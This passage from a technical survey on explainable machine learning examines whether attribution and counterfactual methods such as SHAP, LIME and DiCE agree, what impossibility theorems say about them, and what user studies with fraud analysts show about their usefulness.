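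A bank could use such a theory for questions that an ExplanationCard can't answer. For a refused applicant, it could look for a nearby rule that leads to approval. But the surrogate only has to match the model on recorded cases, so the bank would need to run the proposed change through the model before showing it to anyone. Even perfect agreement on recorded cases may not carry over to new ones, because the program can give an awkward case a rule of its own.

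Müller and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed. A bank that retrains its model every month would have to recheck the recorded cases each time and probably revise many rules. Müller and colleagues also put off designing interfaces until needs arise, so somebody still has to find out what each recipient wants to know.

### Language models in the role of the recipient

A language model that can write for different audiences might also be able to stand in for them when an organisation compares explanation methods. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.4 answer as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. The model rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, DiCE, partial dependence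 plots and permutation importance, a global method that shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's performance drops.

No method was rated highest on every criterion. Among text-only explanations, SHAP had the highest ratings for faithfulness and transparency, DiCE for clarity and actionability, and permutation importance for simplicity. DiCE beat SHAP by 0.40 points on actionability, which fits the loan example. Ratings also varied with the assigned role. On average, the end user rated simplicity 1.84 points lower than the developer did. However, the prompt had told the end user to want "a clear, simple explanation", so the gap partly reflects how the researchers described that role.

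Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared some of the language model's ratings with those of 48 people recruited online. The participants rated SHAP and DiCE explanations of a single case about whether a customer would leave a telephone company. Across 32 average ratings (four text-only explanations on eight dimensions), the correlation between the people's rankings and the model's was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

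That figure is weaker support for choosing a method than it seems, because it combines all eight dimensions. A judge could do fairly well just by knowing that explanations tend to be clearer than they are actionable. For actionability alone, the correlation was −0.89, meaning that the language model ranked the four explanations in nearly the opposite order to the participants. Four explanations are too few to establish a general pattern, but they don't support DiCE's lead on actionability, which matters most to the loan applicant.

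A counterfactual can look more useful than it is. One of the DiCE explanations would change the model's prediction, but partly by raising a customer's total charges from about 221 to more than 8,000. It is hard to see what a customer or manager could do with this information.

The ratings also depend on which language model does the judging. GPT-5.4's simplicity rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.09 with Mistral Small 4's. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using such ratings for screening, alongside studies with people. Their comparison averaged the ratings across all participants and all four roles, so it didn't test whether, for example, the simulated manager's ratings match those of real managers.

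## Do method properties hold from one use case to the next?

A general mapping depends on descriptions of methods that stay true when other organisations reuse them, whether a person, a formula or a language model makes the choice. Some entries on a method card clearly do. A counterfactual names a change to the input in a hospital or a bank, and a method that needs the training data needs it everywhere. Entries for fidelity and stability may not stay true. If a researcher measures SHAP's fidelity on a model of house prices and writes "high" on the card, a bank that copies the entry assumes that the result holds for a different model, different data and a different question.

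### How often methods disagree

Popular methods often give incompatible explanations of the same output, so they can't all be describing the model faithfully in the same sense. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, because methods use different scales. They worried when two explanations had different top features, ranked those features differently, or disagreed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the output.

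Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which the refused loan applicant can illustrate. With the average applicant as the baseline, the SHAP attributions were −2 for income, −1 for debts and −3 for the missed payment. Suppose an analyst reruns SHAP with a blank application as the baseline, one with no income, debts or missed payments. The blank application scores 0, and the attributions become 8 for income, −2 for debts and −3 for the missed payment, which add up to the applicant's score of 3.

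| Measure | What it compares | Result for the two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same direction | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
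| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

Both lists come from SHAP and both are exactly right, but income counts for the applicant in one and against the applicant in the other. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that changing a method's settings can cause disagreement, just as changing the method can.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. When Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features and, less consistently, with the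 complexity of the model. Agreement between two methods in one use case is therefore a poor guide to whether they will agree in another.

In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for predictions that a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. When they thought a pair disagreed, they could pick the explanation they would rely on. They picked SHAP 66.7% of the time and a method called Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition. In 23% of cases, the reason was that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, which is a small general mapping from a data type to methods.

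The study's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know how to resolve disagreements between methods, comes from the 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. Even if two methods had agreed, both could have been wrong.

### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

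Much of this disagreement has a mathematical explanation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all do the same basic thing. Each alters the input x₀ in some way, then looks for a simple function g that imitates the model f on the altered inputs:

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

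G is the set of allowed simple functions, which are linear for these methods. Z describes the alterations ξ, which defines the "neighbourhood" of x₀. The loss ℓ measures how badly g imitates f by comparing either their outputs or their gradients (the rates at which the outputs change with each feature). The eight methods differ only in Z and ℓ.

| Methods | How they alter the input | Income, debts, missed payments |
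|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Add small random amounts | 2, −1, −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Scale the whole input towards zero | 8, −2, −3 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | Set features to zero | 8, −2, −3 |

KernelSHAP is a common way to approximate SHAP. C-LIME is a version of LIME that makes small numerical changes, like the simple form that returned the bank's weights in the original loan example. The last column applies Han and colleagues' result for linear models to that bank. Methods that add small amounts return the weights, and the others return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value. This fits what Krishna and colleagues saw in tabular data, where Vanilla Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with Gradient × Input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

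Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). This is because no function in G keeps its error below d(f, G) everywhere, so the explanation's error must reach at least that level at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

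The second bank, for example, treats any debt below 10,000 euros as 10,000. Around the applicant's debts of 20,000 euros, a straight line with a weight of −1 matches the score exactly. For an applicant with no debts, the same line predicts a score of 5, but the model gives 4. No straight line fits the whole range from 0 to 20,000 euros, and even the best one is off by 0.25 somewhere. The theorem guarantees that the −1 line has an error of at least 0.25 in some neighbourhood, and here the error reaches 1.

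The exception is a model that belongs to G. The first bank's formula is linear, so d(f, G) is zero and one linear explanation can be right on every input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues more generally that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, though a local explanation can be simple and still accurate over a limited range.

The theorem doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood matters to anyone. If the second bank's applicant can pay off only 5,000 euros, the line with a weight of −1 gives the correct new score. The line fails only for someone who can pay off more than 10,000. The neighbourhood that matters therefore depends on what the applicant can do, which the needs card records.

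Han and colleagues' rule for choosing a method starts with a check called model recovery. If the model is simple enough to belong to G, the method should be able to return the model itself. For continuous features such as income, the check favours Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, or modified versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. For yes-or-no features, it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion. For features with several separate values, such as counts, none of the eight methods passes in general, and Han and colleagues recommend designing a new one. The user then picks the passing method whose neighbourhood best suits the context.

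This rule is fully general because it depends only on the type of data. It also contradicts the habit of using SHAP for all tabular data. But the bank's data mix continuous amounts with a count of missed payments, so no single recommendation covers them. The values 8, −2 and −3 also count as a failure under the rule because they aren't the model's weights, even though they are the correct answer for someone who asks what makes up the score of 3. And the rule's last step, choosing the neighbourhood, requires knowledge of the use case.

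The fidelity score on a method card also depends partly on choices made by whoever designed the test. Han and colleagues took a neural network that predicts life expectancy, altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, and checked how little the output changed. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.

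### What an attribution leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a person can infer about a model's behaviour near one input from an attribution. Their main theorem, published in PNAS in 2024, applies under three conditions.

The first condition is that the method is complete, so its attributions add up to the gap between the output and the average output over a baseline:

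φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The second condition is that the method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would receive from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions. The third condition is that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any chosen way near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition. The baseline must also include some cases outside the neighbourhood of x, as it nearly always does.

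With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(x) − E[f(X)]. Suppose the baseline is uniform over [−1, 1] and x = 0. The models f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all output 0 at that point and average 0 over the baseline, so the attribution is 0 for each. It therefore can't show whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

For linear models such as f(x) = x and f(x) = 0, the problem arises only where x equals the baseline average. Anywhere else, dividing the attribution by x minus that average gives the weight. With richer models, the problem also occurs at other inputs. For example, f(x) = x has an attribution of 0.5 at x = 0.5. A model that outputs 1 for every positive x and 0 otherwise has the same attribution, because its output is 1 and its average output is 0.5. Yet small changes to x around 0.5 don't affect its output. A model that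 always outputs 1 behaves the same as this second model near x = 0.5, but its attribution is 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours someone might want to tell apart. They treat the user as running a test based only on the attribution. Specificity is the chance of recognising one behaviour correctly, sensitivity is the chance of recognising the other, and each is taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

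specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. Without further assumptions about the model, SHAP users have no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

A worst-case result may not apply to the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including credit approvals) and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

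People read SHAP as answering these questions, even if it isn't guaranteed to answer either. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result.

They propose defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether any of ten features matters, you can vary them many times and watch the output. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a change of more than 1%, with no false alarms. Answering the refused applicant's question about clearing the debts takes only one evaluation.

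### Extending the limits to counterfactuals

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the idea that counterfactuals are the faithful method for showing what would happen after a change. A bank might list them for that purpose if SHAP can't do it. The paper starts with all the models that could have produced a given output, then keeps only those that would also have produced the given explanation. It calls the explanation "informative" if the remaining set is less complex than the original, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

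Under this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP and Anchors are uninformative when it could be any decision tree. For example, if a model is known to be linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient may describe only a wiggle, so it gives almost no information about the model a short distance away.

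Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. That conclusion seems right for an auditor who wants to learn about the model as a whole, but too strong for a loan applicant. "You would have been approved with no debts" is a fact about one other application, and the bank can check it. Although it rules out few possible models, it answers the applicant's question.

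It can still mislead. At the first bank, clearing the debts brings the applicant's score to exactly 5, the minimum for approval. If the applicant's income then falls by 1,000 euros, the score drops to 4.8 and the bank refuses again. One remedy Günther and colleagues propose is to give explanations that remain valid in a region around the input, and an applicant would benefit from knowing how large that region is.

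### Stability depends on the data and the model

Adding stability under retraining to the method card would take more than recording one value. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly related. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which is different from completeness in the theorem about guessing.

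Suppose a credit model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which largely overlap. One training run may rely more on income and the next more on the ratio, with equally good predictions. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes between runs, so a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to report a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

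They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1% and leaves interchangeable features tied. This suits a developer deciding which features matter for a problem, but is less suitable for a refused applicant, because the average may not describe the one model that made the decision.

Attributions can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. A bank that replaces one type with another could therefore give customers different reasons for the same decisions.

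The name "SHAP" is also ambiguous when features are related. To calculate a score without the applicant's income, SHAP can fill in incomes from applicants in general or only from applicants who are otherwise similar. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to this dependence and to interactions between features, and gives a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree. The method may apply across use cases, but the regions have to be found again for each model and dataset.

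### Faithful in what sense?

Even with the data, the model and the version of SHAP fixed, "faithful" can mean several things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight measures. Some check whether attributions predict changes in the output. Others check whether altering the features an explanation names changes the output, or whether the output stays the same when only those features remain. The paper shows that measures of these different kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

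Their main example is the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a refusal in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

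| Factor | Shapley value | Risk removed by correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry, although correcting it would help most.

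Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If an applicant has both a short history and high use of credit, and either is enough to trigger the whole penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, so the ranking would show no effect for either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness is not enough unless someone also specifies what the explanation should establish. For refusal notices, they find good reasons to compare the applicant with someone near the approval threshold, but they leave open how to treat factors that act together.

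### Entries that name a question

It is therefore unsafe to reuse a single faithfulness score for SHAP, such as the 5 out of 5 that Sovrano and colleagues gave exact Shapley values on two properties, without stating which question the score applies to. A more reliable entry would say that SHAP divides the gap between one output and a specified average among the features, and that it doesn't in general show the effect of changing a feature. Both statements hold in any bank or hospital. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions, including what the method compares the input with and how it represents a missing feature. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) sorts methods by whether they explain one output, the model's overall sensitivity to its features or its performance, and by how they handle related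 features and interactions.

The theorems leave room for mappings built on entries like these, and each has limits of its own.

| Result | What it covers | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | Eight local attribution methods | Models as simple as the explanation; methods such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT |
| No better than guessing | Complete and linear attribution, including SHAP | Gradients, LIME, counterfactuals; models known to be simple |
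| Uninformative explanations | Gradients, SHAP, Anchors, counterfactuals | Models known to be simple or robust; explanations valid across a region |
| Unstable rankings | Rankings of strongly related features across retrained models | Rankings that allow ties |

None of the four deals with showing an applicant similar past cases, and none rules out mapping the question "What would happen if I cleared my debts?" to running the model with the debts removed. That answer is exact for any model, provided the bank also changes everything else that would change with the debts. Deciding what else would change takes knowledge of the applicant.

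## Do good properties make an explanation useful?

An explanation can be completely accurate and still not change what its recipient does. Fidelity and stability are properties of the explanation, but an organisation usually wants better decisions, faster decisions, or people who understand the model. Unless good properties reliably lead to those results, a bank has to test methods on people rather than choose one from its method card.

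Researchers call a test "application-grounded" when real users do their real task with real data. Such tests are rare, partly because experts' time is expensive. Three related studies cover one use case, reviewing possibly fraudulent payments to an online retailer. A model scores each payment for risk, and the system automatically approves the safest payments and rejects the riskiest. Professional analysts decide most of the cases in between, where the model is least certain.

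### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

In the first study, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*) had three analysts accept or decline payments in three stages. The analysts first saw only data such as the shipping address and billing email, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score as well.

The model was built from decision trees, and the explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for such models. Each explanation listed six features in the same layout, with green for those that lowered the risk and red for those that raised it. Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

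| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |

Adding the score to the data saved about 15 seconds per payment, but accuracy fell to little better than guessing. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, though this may have been due to chance. Jesus and colleagues counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.10. The fall in accuracy after adding the score met that standard (p = 0.08), but none of the gains from adding explanations did.

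The evidence on speed is stronger. Analysts were significantly faster when they had the score, with or without an explanation, than when they had only the data. They were also faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME (p < 0.01) or SHAP (p = 0.091).

After each explanation, the analysts rated how much it had helped. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers, and they rated LIME below the other two on whether it had sped up their decision. LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations. An analyst learns little about a particular payment from a reason given for nearly all of them, yet explanations that vary so little could do well on a test of stability.

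### A more realistic test

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the comparison with the same analysts and the same retailer's model. They made seven changes to bring the test closer to the analysts' normal work and make the comparison more informative:

- The fraud rate was 15%, the actual rate, instead of 50%.
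- The main measure of a good decision was revenue instead of accuracy.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they normally can.
- Two control conditions showed fake explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the IP address.
- Every condition had 500 payments.
- Analysts answered the same questions about confidence and information quality in every condition, including those without explanations.
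- The researchers interviewed the analysts afterwards.

The revenue measure, "percent dollar regret", is the share of achievable revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose from sales data and conversations with the analysts, it comes to

Share lost = (0.8 × legitimate payments blocked + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all legitimate payments)

where each quantity is a total in dollars. A legitimate payment of $100 is worth $400, because the customer's expected future business adds $300. Blocking it costs $80. There is a one-in-two chance of losing the sale ($50) and a one-in-ten chance of losing the future business ($30). Approving a fraud of the same size costs $300, to cover the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

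Accuracy gives equal weight to approving a fraudulent payment and rejecting a legitimate one. At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is more often than the analysts were in any condition.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time | Passed to a senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
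| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

None of the three real methods improved revenue or accuracy over the score alone. SHAP (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03) made the analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations led to much the same results as the real ones, although a random list of features has almost no fidelity.

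The analysts were less confident with the fake explanations and thought the information was worse, but their decisions were about as good. With real explanations, their confidence rose but their decisions did not improve. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. If the retailer had chosen the method that made analysts most confident, it would have picked LIME, which had the highest losses, although the differences in losses were not significant.

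One conclusion of the first study clearly survived, namely that the score speeds up the work, though this depends partly on how time is counted. The averages include ten minutes for every payment passed to a senior colleague, and about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from analysts passing on fewer payments. Explanations also remained faster than data alone on this measure. But without the ten-minute allowance, analysts would have taken about 44 seconds with data alone and 48 or 49 with SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

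The second study did not reproduce the first study's conclusions about accuracy. Decisions based on data alone were the most accurate in the first study but the least accurate in the second. Showing the score no longer reduced accuracy, so there was no loss for explanations to reverse. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it wasn't. The two studies therefore disagree less about explanations than this description suggests.

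LIME also went from the slowest of the three methods in the first study to the fastest in the second, and from the least liked to the one that inspired the most confidence. However, the analysts answered different questions in each study, and the second study found no significant difference in performance between the three methods.

Because the design changes were made together, it is unclear which mattered most. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud rate contributed, since analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent.

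### Simulated analysts

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a cheaper experiment could have predicted these results. Its "simulated users" were machine learning models trained to detect fraud from the payment data, the original model's score and one method's explanations. If an explanation contains useful information about fraud, a simulated user should be able to use it, even if a busy person wouldn't.

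The simulated users lost 7.1% of revenue with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation. The margins of error overlapped, so Martin and colleagues concluded that the methods performed equally well and that the simulation agreed with the human study. This agreement is fairly weak, since two small tests can both miss the same difference.

Their figures are also hard to compare across methods, because each method had its own set of 500 payments. The original fraud model lost 16.4% of revenue on LIME's set but only 10.2% on TreeInterpreter's, so LIME's payments may have been harder. LIME ranks first if the methods are compared by how much the simulated users reduced the original model's losses. The reduction was 37% with LIME, 30% with TreeInterpreter, 26% with SHAP and 27% with no explanation.

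Martin and colleagues then removed the payment data, leaving the simulated users with only the score and the explanation. Losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter, at 7.2%, rose somewhat with SHAP, to 9.7%, and jumped to 15.2% with LIME. An analyst who reads only the score and the explanation might therefore do better with TreeInterpreter, though nobody has tested that on analysts.

Another measure, feature alignment, compared the explanations with the analysts' views. The three analysts rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how important each feature was to various reasons for calling a payment fraudulent or legitimate. For fraudulent payments, the features in TreeInterpreter's explanations averaged 2.21, SHAP's 2.15 and LIME's 2.05. For legitimate payments, TreeInterpreter's averaged 1.28, and SHAP's and LIME's both averaged 1.22. High alignment may make an explanation easier to accept, but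 one that lists only what analysts already check may not help them much.

The simulated users were no better than the original fraud score at predicting an analyst's decision on a particular payment. Martin and colleagues recommend using simulated users to shortlist methods, but not to replace studies that have human participants.

### Best by which measure?

Together, the three studies show how far the choice of measure can affect the choice of method.

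| Measure | LIME | SHAP | TreeInterpreter | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' accuracy, 2021 | 58.6% | 59.7% | 56.5% | SHAP |
| Analysts' time, 2021 | 50.3 s | 45.7 s | 43.0 s | TreeInterpreter |
| Analysts' accuracy, 2022 | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.9% | LIME |
| Analysts' time, 2022 | 57.7 s | 67.3 s | 65.6 s | LIME |
| Revenue lost by analysts, 2022 | 11.6% | 9.7% | 10.0% | SHAP |
| Revenue lost by simulated users, 2023 | 10.3% | 8.1% | 7.1% | TreeInterpreter |
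| Feature alignment, fraudulent payments, 2023 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.21 | TreeInterpreter |

Each method in the table comes first at least once, even though the recipients, the task and the type of model were the same throughout. Many of the gaps are small enough to be chance, so the table doesn't show that any method is best on a given measure. But it does show that "works well for fraud analysts" would be an unreliable entry on a method card unless it named the measure and the test conditions. The experts' stated priorities by purpose don't help in choosing between these measures, because the measures all concern the same purpose, supporting a decision.

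The right measure can also change within one organisation. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers often adjust the analysts' goals. Around Black Friday, for example, analysts might have to review payments faster than at other times of year.

Defenders of these methods can fairly object that three analysts are too few to reveal a small benefit. When Martin and colleagues recalculated the analysts' losses with margins of error, the 90% interval was 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. Saving one percentage point of revenue would be worth a lot to a large retailer, and this test could easily have missed a benefit of that size. It could also have missed small differences in accuracy, because with 500 payments per condition, a difference must be about four points to be significant at the 10% level.

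The analysts also had little chance to learn, because the experiment gave them none of the regular feedback on mistakes that they get in their normal work. They saw SHAP first and the fake explanations last, so practice may partly explain why SHAP seemed slow. One analyst gave up on explanations that made no sense, while another carefully checked them against the data. With only three people, such habits could affect the averages considerably.

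Given these studies, the three methods seem unlikely to help fraud analysts much, but the points above make it unsafe to conclude that explanations never help them. All three methods are feature attributions, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals or similar past cases might have done better. The analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features related to their team's past decisions.

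### Does higher fidelity improve understanding?

The fraud studies compared whole methods, which differ in many ways at once. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated fidelity, which it calls correctness. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. The answer depended on whether a particular stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The line also had random bumps of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band, to find this stretch.

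The band marked exactly the right stretch for one group. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then classified 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
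| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70% fidelity but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, where people were close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. These results suggest a threshold, so a minimum for fidelity fits them better than a weighted total. A weighted total would give a method as much credit for rising from 55% to 70% as from 70% to 85%, although only the second improvement clearly helped anyone. The right minimum probably depends on the task.

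Many participants did little better than chance even with perfect explanations, and most could not name the pattern. High fidelity was therefore not enough for most people to understand a very simple rule.

The experiment used no real AI model, and its explanations were wrong in only one way. A real method might make other errors, such as omitting a feature or reversing its effect. Predicting an AI's output is also different from doing a job with its help. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's success at such predictions did not indicate how well explanations helped with a real task.

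Earlier comparisons of image explanations reviewed by Baer and colleagues found no consistent link between fidelity scores and human performance. In one, more faithful explanations were associated with worse understanding on some datasets. The methods also differed in appearance and complexity, so fidelity may not have caused these results.

The evidence on counterfactual explanations also gives little support for choosing an explanation by its score. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated measures of quality correlate only weakly with people's ratings, and that the correlations vary a lot between datasets. Combining several measures didn't reliably improve the match. The ratings are opinions about quality, so this result doesn't show whether the measures predict better decisions.

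There is even less evidence for stability, because none of these experiments varied it separately. The closest test used interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values instead of a single one. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied on an AI more with these explanations than with none when they could see all the features, but not when the researchers hid key features. Ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect on reliance. Greater reliance is also an improvement only when the AI is right.

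### When do explanations improve decisions?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by how much it improves a decision. They start from an ideal decision-maker who sees all the inputs and the model's output and knows exactly how they relate to the truth. An explanation computed from those inputs and that output gives this person no new information, so it has no value to them. Real people can benefit from explanations only because they overlook or misuse some of what they see.

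It follows that one can estimate how much room there is for improvement before testing any explanation:

Room for improvement = best possible result from the inputs − best possible result from people's unaided decisions

If the difference is small, even a perfectly faithful explanation can't add much.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments on two tasks. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar examples raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so a large part of LIME's benefit may have had little to do with fidelity. In the other task, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of four kinds of explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point, and some lowered it slightly. The explanations contained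 little that people had not already worked out.

This idea gives a general rule of sorts, that explanations should cover what the recipient would otherwise miss. The rule applies to both fraud analysts and doctors, but someone still has to find out what each of them misses.

Broader reviews disagree about whether explanations help on average. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results comparing people, AI and the two together. Guo and colleagues report that it found explanations did not significantly improve decisions. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) notes that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in joint judgement tasks such as fraud analysis.

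The same team's newer analysis is more favourable. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, an experiment on radiology reports, also links explanations to more accurate decisions by readers without medical training.

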